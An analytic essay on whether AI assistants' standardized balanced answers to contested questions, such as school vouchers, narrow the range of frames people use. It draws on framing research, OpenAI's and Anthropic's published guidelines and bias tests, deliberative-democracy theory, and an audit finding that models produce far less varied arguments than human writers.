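# Standardized balanced AI answers and convergence in how people frame public debates

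## What balanced AI answers are, and what framing means

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude political and moral questions as well as practical ones. Where the public disagrees, both companies want the assistant to set out the main viewpoints fairly and leave the conclusion to the user. This policy is appealing because few people would want a company with such a large audience to tell its users how to vote. But if very many people receive the same few viewpoints and the same account of what the dispute is about, they may come to frame it in similar ways, even while disagreeing as much as before. This side effect is called framing convergence, which means a fall in the variety of frames across a population, whether or not the split between the sides changes.

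School vouchers, for example, give families public money to spend on private schooling. If asked whether vouchers are a good idea, an assistant that follows the policy might answer roughly like this: "Supporters argue that vouchers let parents choose, offer poorer children a way out of failing schools, and push public schools to improve. Critics reply that vouchers take money from the schools most children attend and give public funds to religious institutions. Studies of test scores have mixed results, so much depends on how one weighs parental choice against investment in public education."

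Neither side could call this answer unfair, but it has fixed which viewpoints appear, how many there are and, mostly in its last sentence, what the debate is about. Many people who care about vouchers would not find their concern in it. A rural parent with no private school within fifty miles may oppose vouchers as a subsidy for the suburbs. A home-schooling family may oppose them because state money tends to bring state rules. The mother of a disabled boy may want to know whether a private school that accepts the voucher owes him the legal protections he has now. Some older opponents in Virginia will remember the tuition grants that helped white families avoid integrated schools. These people are for vouchers, against them or undecided, like everyone else, but each has a different idea of what the question is.

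A short answer has to leave things out, as an encyclopedia or a schoolteacher does, and a single such answer has little effect on public debate. The effect may be greater if many answers repeat the same selection. A balanced-perspective template is a recurring form of answer that lists a fixed set of viewpoints on a contested question and endorses none. Later sections use audits of assistants' output to examine whether they produce such templates.

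### Frames and considerations

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1987), in *The Changing Culture of Affirmative Action*, described a frame as a central organizing idea that gives meaning to a series of events and conveys what a controversy is about. Two years later, in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, they traced several frames through decades of American coverage, including nuclear power as technological progress, as a route to energy independence, and as a technology that had escaped human control. They also observed that a frame usually leaves room for a range of positions, so two people who both think of nuclear power as a question of cost may still disagree about whether reactors are worth the money.

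Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. An answer can be balanced on one of these elements and uniform on another. The specimen answer on vouchers is balanced about the remedy but much less open about the problem, which it defines as how a school system should provide good schooling and who should pay. Someone else might define the problem as segregation or the legal position of disabled pupils.

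Here, a frame is an account of what a controversy is about that makes some considerations matter more than others. A consideration is a single reason, value or fact that a person applies to an issue.

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. Equivalence framing rewords the same facts. In the best-known case, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die. Emphasis framing selects which considerations to stress. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people a television news report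 that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak.

Balanced AI answers frame debates mainly through emphasis. Someone who reverses a choice because "200 saved" was reworded as "400 dead" is being inconsistent, but thinking more about public order after hearing about it is not a mistake. Framing could therefore converge without anyone being deceived or reasoning badly, as many sensible people take in accurate and fair summaries.

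### Which side people take, and what they think about

A message can leave people on the same side, just as firmly, and still change what they think about. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, set out a simple model that makes this easy to see. They treat an attitude as a weighted sum,

A = Σ vᵢ wᵢ

where vᵢ is how favourably a person judges the thing in the light of consideration i, and wᵢ is how much that consideration weighs with her.

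Suppose a mother's attitude to vouchers rests on two considerations from her own life. Other pupils bully her son at his present school, which counts strongly in favour (v = +2, weight 0.6). The nearest private school is a long bus ride away, which counts somewhat against (v = −1, weight 0.4). Her attitude is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, mildly in favour. She then reads a balanced answer, and afterwards she thinks about parental choice (+2, weight 0.6) and about money leaving the public schools (−1, weight 0.4). Her attitude is still 0.8. A pollster who asked her to mark it on a scale would record no effect, but one who asked what came to mind when she thought about vouchers would find that every consideration had changed. Her brother-in-law, a teacher who opposes vouchers because he fears for his job, might take up the same two considerations but put most of the weight on the money. They would disagree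 as much as before, but now about the considerations in the assistant's answer.

Real changes will be messier and mostly smaller than this. The arithmetic only shows that two quantities can move separately. The direction of opinion is which side a person takes, and how strongly. The content of thought is which considerations a person raises when asked about an issue in their own words. Most surveys measure direction, because it is cheap to measure. Content takes open-ended questions and someone to sort the replies, and it is where framing convergence would show. (One experiment on vouchers did collect people's own thoughts after they had read both sides; it comes later.)

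The question here is therefore how much the framing varies, which is separate from slant. Answers that all favour one party may still argue for it in many different ways, and answers that favour no party may all frame the debate the same way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the version released on October 29, 2026, now rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the manner of an answer should suit the user's language, culture and preferences, but kept objectivity as a firmer standard.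 Users and developers may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

The model may therefore vary its tone freely between users, but by default it may not vary its political viewpoint. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces OpenAI's example of this rule. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on agency deference (how far courts should accept a federal agency's reading of the law). In the approved answer, supporters describe the decision as restoring judicial responsibility and checking agency power, while critics expect weaker expert regulation and more lawsuits. The rejected answer tells the user that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT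 comprenne vos intentions* also reports that such a user should get both camps' arguments unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan account.

The approved answer is clearly the better of the two, but it also frames the dispute as courts against agencies. A reader might reasonably blame legislators who write vague statutes instead, or the industries that can afford to sue. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases, and the complaint applies here. The example shows the easy choice of a balanced answer over a partisan one, but not how to make the difficult choice between several balanced answers that describe different disputes.

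OpenAI has a good reason for refusing to tailor political answers to the user, since an assistant that told Democrats and Republicans what each wanted to hear would be flattering them and might well drive them further apart. But the rule also removes one thing that could have made answers differ, the user's politics. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave predictability as a reason for written defaults. A model could in theory work out from higher principles each time how to combine a neutral political stance with helping users explore ideas, but its behavior would be less predictable. OpenAI also told the model in the 2025 text to describe "significant" views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. This is a sensible way to filter out crank views, but it also favors arguments that are already prominent. The rural parent's objection to vouchers, for example, is respectable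 but might not count as significant.

The rules against steering do not address this problem either. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers the February 2025 version, reports a ban on steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. It illustrates the ban with climate policy, where the assistant should give both economic and environmental arguments. That pairing is even-handed, but it frames climate policy as a contest between the economy and the environment. It leaves out the views of people who see climate policy as a question of what rich countries owe to poor ones, or of national security.

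Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes as a document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". On contested questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most heated political issues. It also wants Claude to be able to make the case for a position in terms its supporters would accept. Taken seriously, this applies to frames as well as sides, because a home-schooler who fears state rules will not recognise her view in a paragraph about funding.

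Anthropic is also more explicit about scale. Its constitution notes that all copies of a given model share the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Under the heading of pluralism, it also asks Claude to be wary of homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity. This is a general aspiration about cultures and ways of life, and the passage on balanced information sets no rule for how answers to the same question should vary. The additions that Infobae reports from OpenAI's October change log concern context and memory, human agency, social norms, side effects and oversight. The principle of agency, which is meant to strengthen people's capacity to understand and choose, could be read generously to cover the variety of frames they meet, but no item on the list deals directly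 with variety across answers.

All of these clauses state what the companies want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, so readers cannot tell from the rules alone what users actually receive.

### What the companies' bias tests can detect

Both companies test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes the test, which used about 500 prompts on about 100 topics, with each topic worded from five ideological perspectives to test how the model handled charged language. A second language model then graded the answers for five faults: belittling the user's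 view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, two versions of GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than the older GPT-4o and o3.

Unequal coverage is the fault closest to framing, but the grader checks for it only within a single answer. An answer on vouchers loses marks if it gives parental choice three sentences and public funding one, but no answer loses marks if they all give each two sentences and never mention disabled pupils. *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* adds that OpenAI paired each prompt with a reference response written to follow the Spec, as an example of neutrality. Using one reference response per prompt is a natural way to test neutrality, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that a question has several good neutral answers.

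Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposed political standpoints and compares the two responses. A grader checks whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused. These criteria are hard to score. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts alongside its Claude graders, and the two disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response seemed helpful and neutral but had not engaged with the request. A model also scores better on the check for opposing perspectives when it presents the familiar opposing view.

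Suppose one assistant gives every user the same two arguments for vouchers and the same two against. Another also gives two arguments on each side, but draws them from twenty that people hold, so different users learn of different disputes. If both took equal care over tone and length, both would pass OpenAI's test. The first might do slightly better on Anthropic's, because its paired responses would match more closely. Neither company designed its test to tell these assistants apart, and it would be unfair to call that a defect in a test for slant. To tell them apart, a tester would have to compare many answers with one another, then compare the whole set with the views people hold.

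## The argument in theory, and the case that shared framing helps

A comparison of that kind could establish that assistants keep repeating the same few viewpoints. It could not establish that anyone thinks differently after reading them. The argument for framing convergence has four premises, and evidence for one does little for the others:

1. AI answers to a given contested question are alike, both in the viewpoints they list and in their account of the dispute.
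2. These answers reach many people.
3. Reading them shapes what people think the issue is about.
4. The effect lasts, or readers pass it on.

If the answers differ, users learn of different disputes, and each may come away with a narrow idea of the voucher debate. The population may still end up with more frames than it had before. Identical answers may reach few people even if the assistant has a huge audience, because most of its users may never ask about vouchers.

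A reader may also think the answer is fair but keep worrying about the long bus ride to the nearest private school. She has then learned some arguments without changing how she sees the issue. Or her view of the issue may change only briefly. Frequent use could make up for such forgetting, since someone who asks about schools every week is reminded often. A teacher could also make up for it by building a lesson on the answer and teaching its frame to thirty pupils who never asked. If the answers are not alike, though, neither repetition nor conversation will make people converge on them.

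The four premises predict convergence but don't show that it would be bad. Some democratic theorists think agreement on what a dispute is about is one of the best things a divided public can have. This section covers the argument's origins and a model of the effect's size before presenting their case.

### Who defines the alternatives

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Unlike debating teams, political opponents rarely agree beforehand on what the issue is, because each definition helps some people and hurts others. A handbook chapter on the book, *E. E. Schattschneider*, credits it with developing the idea of agenda-setting as a "conflict of conflicts", a struggle over which dispute gets the public's attention. For example, a rural conservative who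 opposes school vouchers is unusual on his own side if the debate is about parental choice, but he has allies in the teachers' unions if it is about what small towns stand to lose.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers who study power by watching who wins decisions miss the disputes that never reach a decision. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. For example, a town council might vote fairly on every school budget for twenty years while nobody raised the district boundaries that kept poor children out of the good schools. The companies' bias tests similarly miss disputes that are never raised.

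The parallel has limits. Bachrach and Baratz reserve the word "power" for cases in which one party gives way because another threatens a sanction, so by their definitions an AI assistant has influence at most. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that their idea conflates covert control with a more general bias in how institutions work. Balanced answers fit the second description, if either. Nothing in the companies' published rules suggests that anyone decided to drop disabled pupils from the voucher debate, though the omission may still matter to the mother of a disabled boy.

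Journalists are a closer parallel, because they too aim at balance. Daniel Hallin's study of American reporting on Vietnam, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), divides the journalist's world into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, reporters feel free to take a side because they assume everyone shares it. In the sphere of deviance, they dismiss or ignore a view. They give each side its due only in the sphere of legitimate controversy, which lies between the other two and whose borders are largely set by the main parties and officials. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists match the range of views in their coverage to the range of debate among officials. He found that critical opinion in the *New York Times* about American funding for the Nicaraguan contras fell away when opposition in Congress weakened in 1986,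 although polls still showed most Americans were against the funding.

OpenAI's preference for "significant" views could indirectly have the same effect. If the press takes its range of views from officials and an assistant takes its range from the press, the assistant's answers may never include a widely held opinion that lacks political backing.

William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) explains why this matters most to people who are losing. A side that keeps losing on the established question can try to recover by raising a new one that divides the winners. In Riker's main example, the Democrats held together a winning coalition of northern and southern voters on economic questions for decades before the Civil War, until their opponents broke it up by pressing the question of slavery in the western territories. Many of those opponents also thought slavery was evil, which Riker's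 strategic account tends to pass over. If every voter in 1840 had consulted a fair summary of national politics, with two arguments a side on tariffs and banking, it would have been harder to make slavery the main issue. An assistant that kept its answers up to date would have added slavery once it was prominent, but people promoting a new frame most need an audience before then.

### Language models and the feedback loop

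Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) raise a related worry about AI in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They review research from linguistics, psychology and computer science, and argue that language models reduce diversity in language, perspective and reasoning, and that this reduction reinforces itself.

The loop starts with training text in which some languages, cultures and ideologies are heavily overrepresented. Developers then train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which favors likely continuations over unusual ones, so common ideas become even more common in the output. People who use the model to write or explore a question pick up its wording and framings, then spread them through their own writing. Developers also train new models on text from existing ones. If that text covers a narrow range of ideas,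 the next model has a narrower range to learn from.

According to the review, even small, insular groups develop internal differences from their members' experience, whereas a system that everyone shares may prevent such differences from forming. This concern applies directly to balanced answers, as does the review's point that models may create an "illusion of ideological pluralism" while the range of viewpoints shrinks. A list of supporters' and critics' arguments could easily create that illusion because it looks varied.

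The evidence is stronger for the early steps of the loop than for the later ones. Sourati and colleagues cite many studies in which model output is less varied than human writing, and several in which people who write with a model drift towards its phrasing or opinions. In one of those experiments, the researchers had deliberately slanted the model. Writing with a model is also a different activity from reading a balanced answer and then thinking for oneself. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge a lack of longitudinal studies, so the later part of the loop, in which users' habits feed back into public discourse, remains largely conjecture.

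Next-word prediction may also not be the cause of balanced templates. In their review, Sourati and colleagues hold that it remains the main influence on a model's behavior even after further training. But the companies' own rules could be enough to produce a narrow selection of viewpoints. If so, a company could widen the selection by changing its rules, without waiting for better training data. Sourati and colleagues also note that models can present other viewpoints when users ask, although they find that models often misrepresent the groups that hold them.

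### How much variety a template could remove

Suppose people hold ten different frames on vouchers, and each is the leading frame for a tenth of the population. The chance that two people picked at random share a leading frame is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The effective number of frames is one divided by this chance, or 10. It equals the plain count when all frames are equally common, and it falls when people concentrate on a few frames, even if somebody still holds each of the others.

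Now let a share *p* of the population, drawn evenly from all ten groups, give up their leading frame and take one from a template that contains three of the ten. They divide evenly among the three. Each template frame ends up with a share of 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*/3, and each of the other seven with 0.1(1 − *p*). Squaring the shares and adding them gives

N = 1 / (0.1 + 0.233*p*²)

where N is the effective number. At *p* = 50 percent, about 22 percent of people hold each template frame, 5 percent hold each of the others, and N is 6.3. At 20 percent it is 9.1, and at 80 percent it is 4.0. None of this requires anyone to change sides, so the split over vouchers can stay the same throughout.

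Because *p* is squared, a small *p* has little effect on N, and *p* is smaller than the share of people who read the answer. Suppose 60 percent read it, half of those take their leading frame from it, and half of those still hold that frame a month later. Then *p* is 15 percent, and N falls only to 9.5. For *p* to reach 50 percent, each of the three fractions would have to be about 80 percent. Repeated use and conversation could raise *p*, and later sections discuss its real values, but if each of the four premises is only moderately true, the combined effect will not be large.

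The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose 70 percent of people already hold one frame, perhaps because a slogan has dominated the news, and nine other frames split the remaining 30 percent equally. The effective number of frames is only 2.0. If half of this population receives a three-frame template that includes the dominant frame, the number rises to about 3.0.

| Share taking their frame from the template | Ten equally common frames at the start | One frame held by 70 percent at the start |
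|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 percent | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| 50 percent | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 80 percent | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 percent | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The same answer will therefore probably add variety to a debate if it replaces a party line, and reduce variety if it replaces what people had worked out from their own lives. Many people will have had no settled view of vouchers for it to replace. Field evidence is needed to show how varied framing was before AI.

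Even where the effective number of frames rises, some people find that fewer others share their frame. In the population with one dominant frame, 23 percent of people start with one of the seven frames outside the template. That share falls to 12 percent when half the population uses the template. The rural parent who thinks of vouchers as a subsidy for the suburbs has fewer people who agree with her framing, although the debate has become more varied by this measure.

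The model counts only each person's leading frame and treats all frames as equally different, although parental choice and school competition are much closer to each other than either is to segregation. It also ignores everything else a person knows, which can change in the opposite direction. Suppose each person can name two considerations about vouchers, and the population as a whole can name twenty. Everyone reads an answer with four considerations and afterwards names those four. Testing each reader separately would show an improvement from two considerations to four, even though the number named across the whole population had fallen from twenty to four.

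If the readers had kept their own two considerations and added the four, each would have had six and the population would have lost nothing. So it matters whether an answer replaces what people already think or adds to it. Sourati and colleagues describe a brainstorming study with a worrying result. People who used ChatGPT had more ideas, and more elaborate ones, than people working unaided, but their ideas were less diverse.

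### The case for agreeing on what the dispute is about

People have trouble settling anything when they don't share an idea of what they are arguing about. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people met to advise the state on HIV-AIDS policy, including gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The Christians saw AIDS as entirely a moral issue, but one activist refused to move the plan forward until the group seriously considered treating it as a public health issue instead.

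Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) use this case in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* to show what people can agree on when they cannot agree on values. Neither side converted the other, but they signed a statement that prevention methods should suit the range of moral views in a community. They recommended moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked.

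Dryzek and Niemeyer call this kind of agreement meta-consensus and distinguish three forms of it. People may accept that their opponents' values are legitimate without ranking those values as their opponents do. They may accept that a disputed belief is credible without holding it. Or they may agree on which options are acceptable and how those options relate to one another, while preferring different ones. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) went on to propose meta-consensus as an ideal outcome of deliberation.

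Agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant has practical as well as moral attractions. People can reach it without giving up their own views on the issue, so it should be possible more often than full agreement. Once they have it, they don't need to argue about fundamentals every time someone makes a claim. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that even theorists who distrust consensus rely on some version of this agreement. Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs open conflict, wants citizens to treat opponents as adversaries rather than enemies. To tell the two apart, citizens must already share some idea of which positions deserve respect.

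A balanced AI answer could plausibly help people understand those they disagree with. An opponent of school vouchers who learns that supporters want to get poorer children out of failing schools has a reason to stop thinking of them as enemies of public education. If this happened across a population, the benefit would be considerable, and it might justify a fall in the number of frames people use.

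There is also an argument from voting. Suppose a committee of three must choose between no vouchers, vouchers for poor families only, and vouchers for all families. They rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | None | Poor families | All families |
| Ben | Poor families | All families | None |
| Cath | All families | None | Poor families |

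Ann and Cath prefer no vouchers to vouchers for poor families. Ann and Ben prefer vouchers for poor families to vouchers for all. Ben and Cath prefer vouchers for all to none. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts the options to a vote two at a time, whichever one she holds back until last will win. Riker thought that such cycles made it meaningless to speak of the will of the people.

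Cath's ranking causes the trouble. When the options are ordered by how many families get public money (none, poor families, all), Ann and Ben each like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Cath ranks both ends above the middle, perhaps because she thinks the state should treat every family alike. Suppose discussion persuades her that the question is how many families to help, and she moves vouchers for poor families up to second place. Ben and Cath then prefer that option to no vouchers, and Ann and Ben prefer it to vouchers for all, so the committee has a stable winner even though its members still have three different first choices. With any odd number of voters whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the median voter's favorite beats every alternative.

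List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether real discussion has this effect, using nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question panels of competing experts, and answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues on which people ranked three or more options. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted before and after deliberation.

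That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points, and by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention. The largest rise was in New Haven, where the proportion of people whose rankings fitted one line went from 52 to 80 percent on the issue of sharing property-tax revenue between towns. On three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, the average hardly changed.

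The participants achieved this even though their agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues. List and colleagues measured that agreement by adding the squared shares of participants favoring each option, which gives the reciprocal of the effective number. In the poll for one Texas electricity company, WTU, the effective number of favored policies rose from 1.8 to 3.6, while the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose from 37 to 50 percent. This combination of more disagreement about what to do and more common structure in that disagreement resembles framing convergence, and List and colleagues consider it a gain for democracy.

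The resemblance is imperfect, because people can rank options along the same line for different reasons. Ann may care about public schools and Ben about the state budget, and the test will still count both as fitting the line. The lack of an overall effect on prominent issues also suggests that AI answers would bring little of this benefit to issues the public has debated for decades, such as abortion or gun control.

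### Agreement supplied ready-made

In the mathematics of voting, it makes no difference where people got their frame. The cycle would disappear whether they found the same line together or all copied it from an assistant. But for the committee to reach a stable outcome, Cath had to give up her concern for equal treatment. That seems acceptable if she did so after hearing the others out, but less so if she did so because equal treatment was not on a list.

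Dryzek and Niemeyer treat an outcome as democratically legitimate to the extent that it is structured by a "free and reasoned" meta-consensus among the people who must live with it. They also warn against a meta-consensus that is too specific, for example when an observer sets the dimension of the dispute instead of letting the participants discover it. A balanced-perspective template comes close to doing this.

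One of their own cases illustrates the difference. A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options for the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. The options ranged from sealing the surface to closing the road. An observer would naturally arrange these by how much access each allows, and a fair summary would probably set out the case for more access and the case for less. As they deliberated, the jurors became more inclined to believe that leaving the road open in any form would encourage damaging development, and they came to see the choice as one between closing the road and all the other options. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, and by the end seven wanted closure. This was only one small jury, but it settled on a different framing from the one an observer would expect.

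Powerful people can also supply the frame. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, monarchists joined with republicans who wanted a directly elected president to present the choice as one of ordinary people against politicians. Before the Deliberative Poll on the referendum, the line that fitted most participants had the directly elected president in the middle, and that option beat the others. After the weekend, the best-fitting line had a president appointed by parliament in the middle, and that option won. The winner changed along with the order of the options, much as Schattschneider would have expected.

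An AI company that aims at neutrality is a better source of frames than a campaign that aims to win. But treating the listed sides neutrally does not make the list a product of free discussion. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that every meta-consensus excludes something, and that one reached too early might weaken a moral crusade, for example if campaigners against racial discrimination had to begin by granting that racist values were legitimate. Ottonelli and Porello (2011) object to the ideal of meta-consensus more generally. They argue that, once all its requirements are spelled out, agreement on a common dimension is highly demanding and "very inhospitable to pluralism".

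List and colleagues also have some evidence on whether people must do the thinking themselves. Participants could have fitted a common line just by copying the rankings of politicians they identified with. To check this, the researchers divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. On the ten issues with enough such questions, the share fitting one line rose by 15 points among the better informed and 5 points among the rest. A factual quiz is a rough measure of thought, and some of the less informed may have copied, but the pattern fits the view that learning caused much of the rise.

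An experiment within the New Haven poll comes closer to the case of AI. Half the participants discussed the airport first and tax revenue second, and the others did the reverse. On tax revenue, most or all of the movement towards a common line happened while each group was discussing it. Little happened between the first interview and the weekend, while participants had the balanced briefing materials at home. Those materials are the closest thing in these studies to a balanced AI answer, and by themselves they seem to have done little. But nobody can be sure how carefully participants read them, and the result comes from one issue and 132 people.

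This finding complicates both sides of the argument. If reading a fair summary barely changes how people structure an issue, AI answers threaten the variety of frames less, but they are also a poor substitute for the discussions that Dryzek, Niemeyer and List admire. If reading does change it, AI answers may bring the voting benefits and some of the mutual respect, but the claim to democratic legitimacy is much weaker.

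AI answers and deliberation differ in degree, since the organizers of a Deliberative Poll also choose the options and write the briefing. Their participants then spend a weekend with people who may think the briefing left out the main issue, and who can persuade the rest of the group. Someone who tells an AI assistant that its answer left out the main issue may well get a better one, but the next person who asks about vouchers will probably get the original answer.

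## Audits of the viewpoints that AI answers contain

Researchers can check whether AI gives different people the same answer by collecting many answers to one question and comparing them. So far, they have mostly compared persuasive essays or examined how many people's views a single answer represents. The evidence on balanced answers is partly indirect, but these audits are still the best available test of the first premise, that AI answers to a contested question are alike.

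### Five models on the same debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared what people and models argue when they write about the same question. They collected 1,039 human essays, with a median length of 352 words, from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that put one question to several invited writers until it ended in 2018. They also collected 448 essays, about three times as long, from 61 *Boston Review* forums, in which contributors reply to a lead essay. They left out questions whose answers change quickly with the news. Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

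The models wrote under three sets of instructions. In the plain condition, a model received only the debate question and answered it several times, separately. In the diverse condition, it had to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one reply, and vary their claims as widely as possible. In the third condition, it received a sketch of one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote from that person's perspective.

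Another language model reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of supporting arguments. It then labeled each pair of arguments from the same debate as substantially overlapping or not. Two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs by hand, and the model's labels matched each researcher's on 93 percent of them.

An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other in its group, but the share of unique arguments depends on how many people are in the group. Suppose six parents write about school vouchers and two of them make the same argument. Four of the six arguments, or 67 percent, are unique. In a random sample of three parents, though, the two who agree will often not both appear, so more of the arguments will look unique. To compare groups fairly, Kim and colleagues calculate the rate to expect in samples of the same size *m*:

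U = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of the arguments that overlap with it. For the six parents and samples of three, the chance is 6/10 for each of the two overlapping arguments and 1 for each of the other four. U is therefore (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 1)/6, or about 87 percent.

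In the *Times* debates, with samples of up to five, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' in the plain condition. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued, in effect, that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease and give up the rest. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about advertisers who play on people's fear of being dirty, or about religious rituals of purification. Seventy-seven percent of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human writer had argued in the same debate, but the models made the same few arguments each time.

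Kim and colleagues calculated the 3.4 percent figure by picking one representative argument from each model's several attempts and comparing the five representatives. This removes any variation between a single model's attempts. The figure therefore shows that models from five companies have nearly the same typical answer, but not that 97 percent of users would read the same argument.

Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers separately checked six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026. That period began before some of the models' training data ended, but it ran past the end of the training data for three of the five models. The gap in these forums was smaller but still large, at 84.0 percent against 35.6 percent.

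Models that made the same main argument also supported it with much the same reasons. Kim and colleagues found 16 *Times* debates in which at least three human writers and all five models had made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0 percent of the writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. Asking one model to write as several different people in turn helped only somewhat; on average, 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique.

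Human writers also tended to give reasons that named a particular case or measure, such as the inadequate flood protection before Hurricane Sandy, or bicycle lanes separated from cars by a physical barrier. The models' reasons more often relied on abstract principles or unnamed research. General reasons overlap more easily than specific ones, which probably explains part of the gap.

### What carries over to balanced answers

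The nine human writers in this study were invited contributors, and their editors presumably chose them to offer different views. Ordinary people asked about cleanliness might well repeat one another much more than these writers did, so the gap between the models and the public is probably smaller than the study's gap between 65 and 3 percent.

The models' task also differed from writing a balanced answer, because an essay has to settle on one main argument. Five models that would all argue for limiting vouchers to poor families might list quite different considerations when asked to set out both sides. We therefore can't infer much about balanced answers from the result for main arguments.

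The result for supporting arguments is more relevant because the half of a balanced answer that begins "supporters argue" is a short list of reasons for a fixed position, which is close to what Kim and colleagues compared in those 16 debates. If models writing in support of vouchers all cite parental choice and competition between schools, they will probably list the same two reasons when they describe what supporters think. But 16 debates is a small sample, and the selection favored questions with an obvious answer, because a question qualified only if several people and every model had given the same answer.

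The diverse condition tested whether the models had other arguments available by asking them for variety. The share of unique main arguments rose sharply, to 45 percent for GPT, 53 percent for Minimax, 58 percent for Claude, 63 percent for DeepSeek and 82 percent for Gemini. Only Gemini exceeded the human writers' 65 percent. But each model recovered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five together recovered 73.9 percent, including nearly every argument that several writers shared but only 67.8 percent of those that a single writer had made. Between 40 and 52 percent of each model's main arguments matched nothing in the human essays.

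Kim and colleagues reasonably treat this as a partial recovery, but a second panel of human writers would also miss many of these arguments. If 65 percent of the writers' arguments match nothing else in a sample of about five, the other writers in the sample recover only about 35 percent. By that standard, a model that recovers half does not look especially narrow. The comparison is rough because the study counts groups of similar arguments in one case and single arguments in the other. Still, it suggests that the models write similar answers by default but could write different ones.

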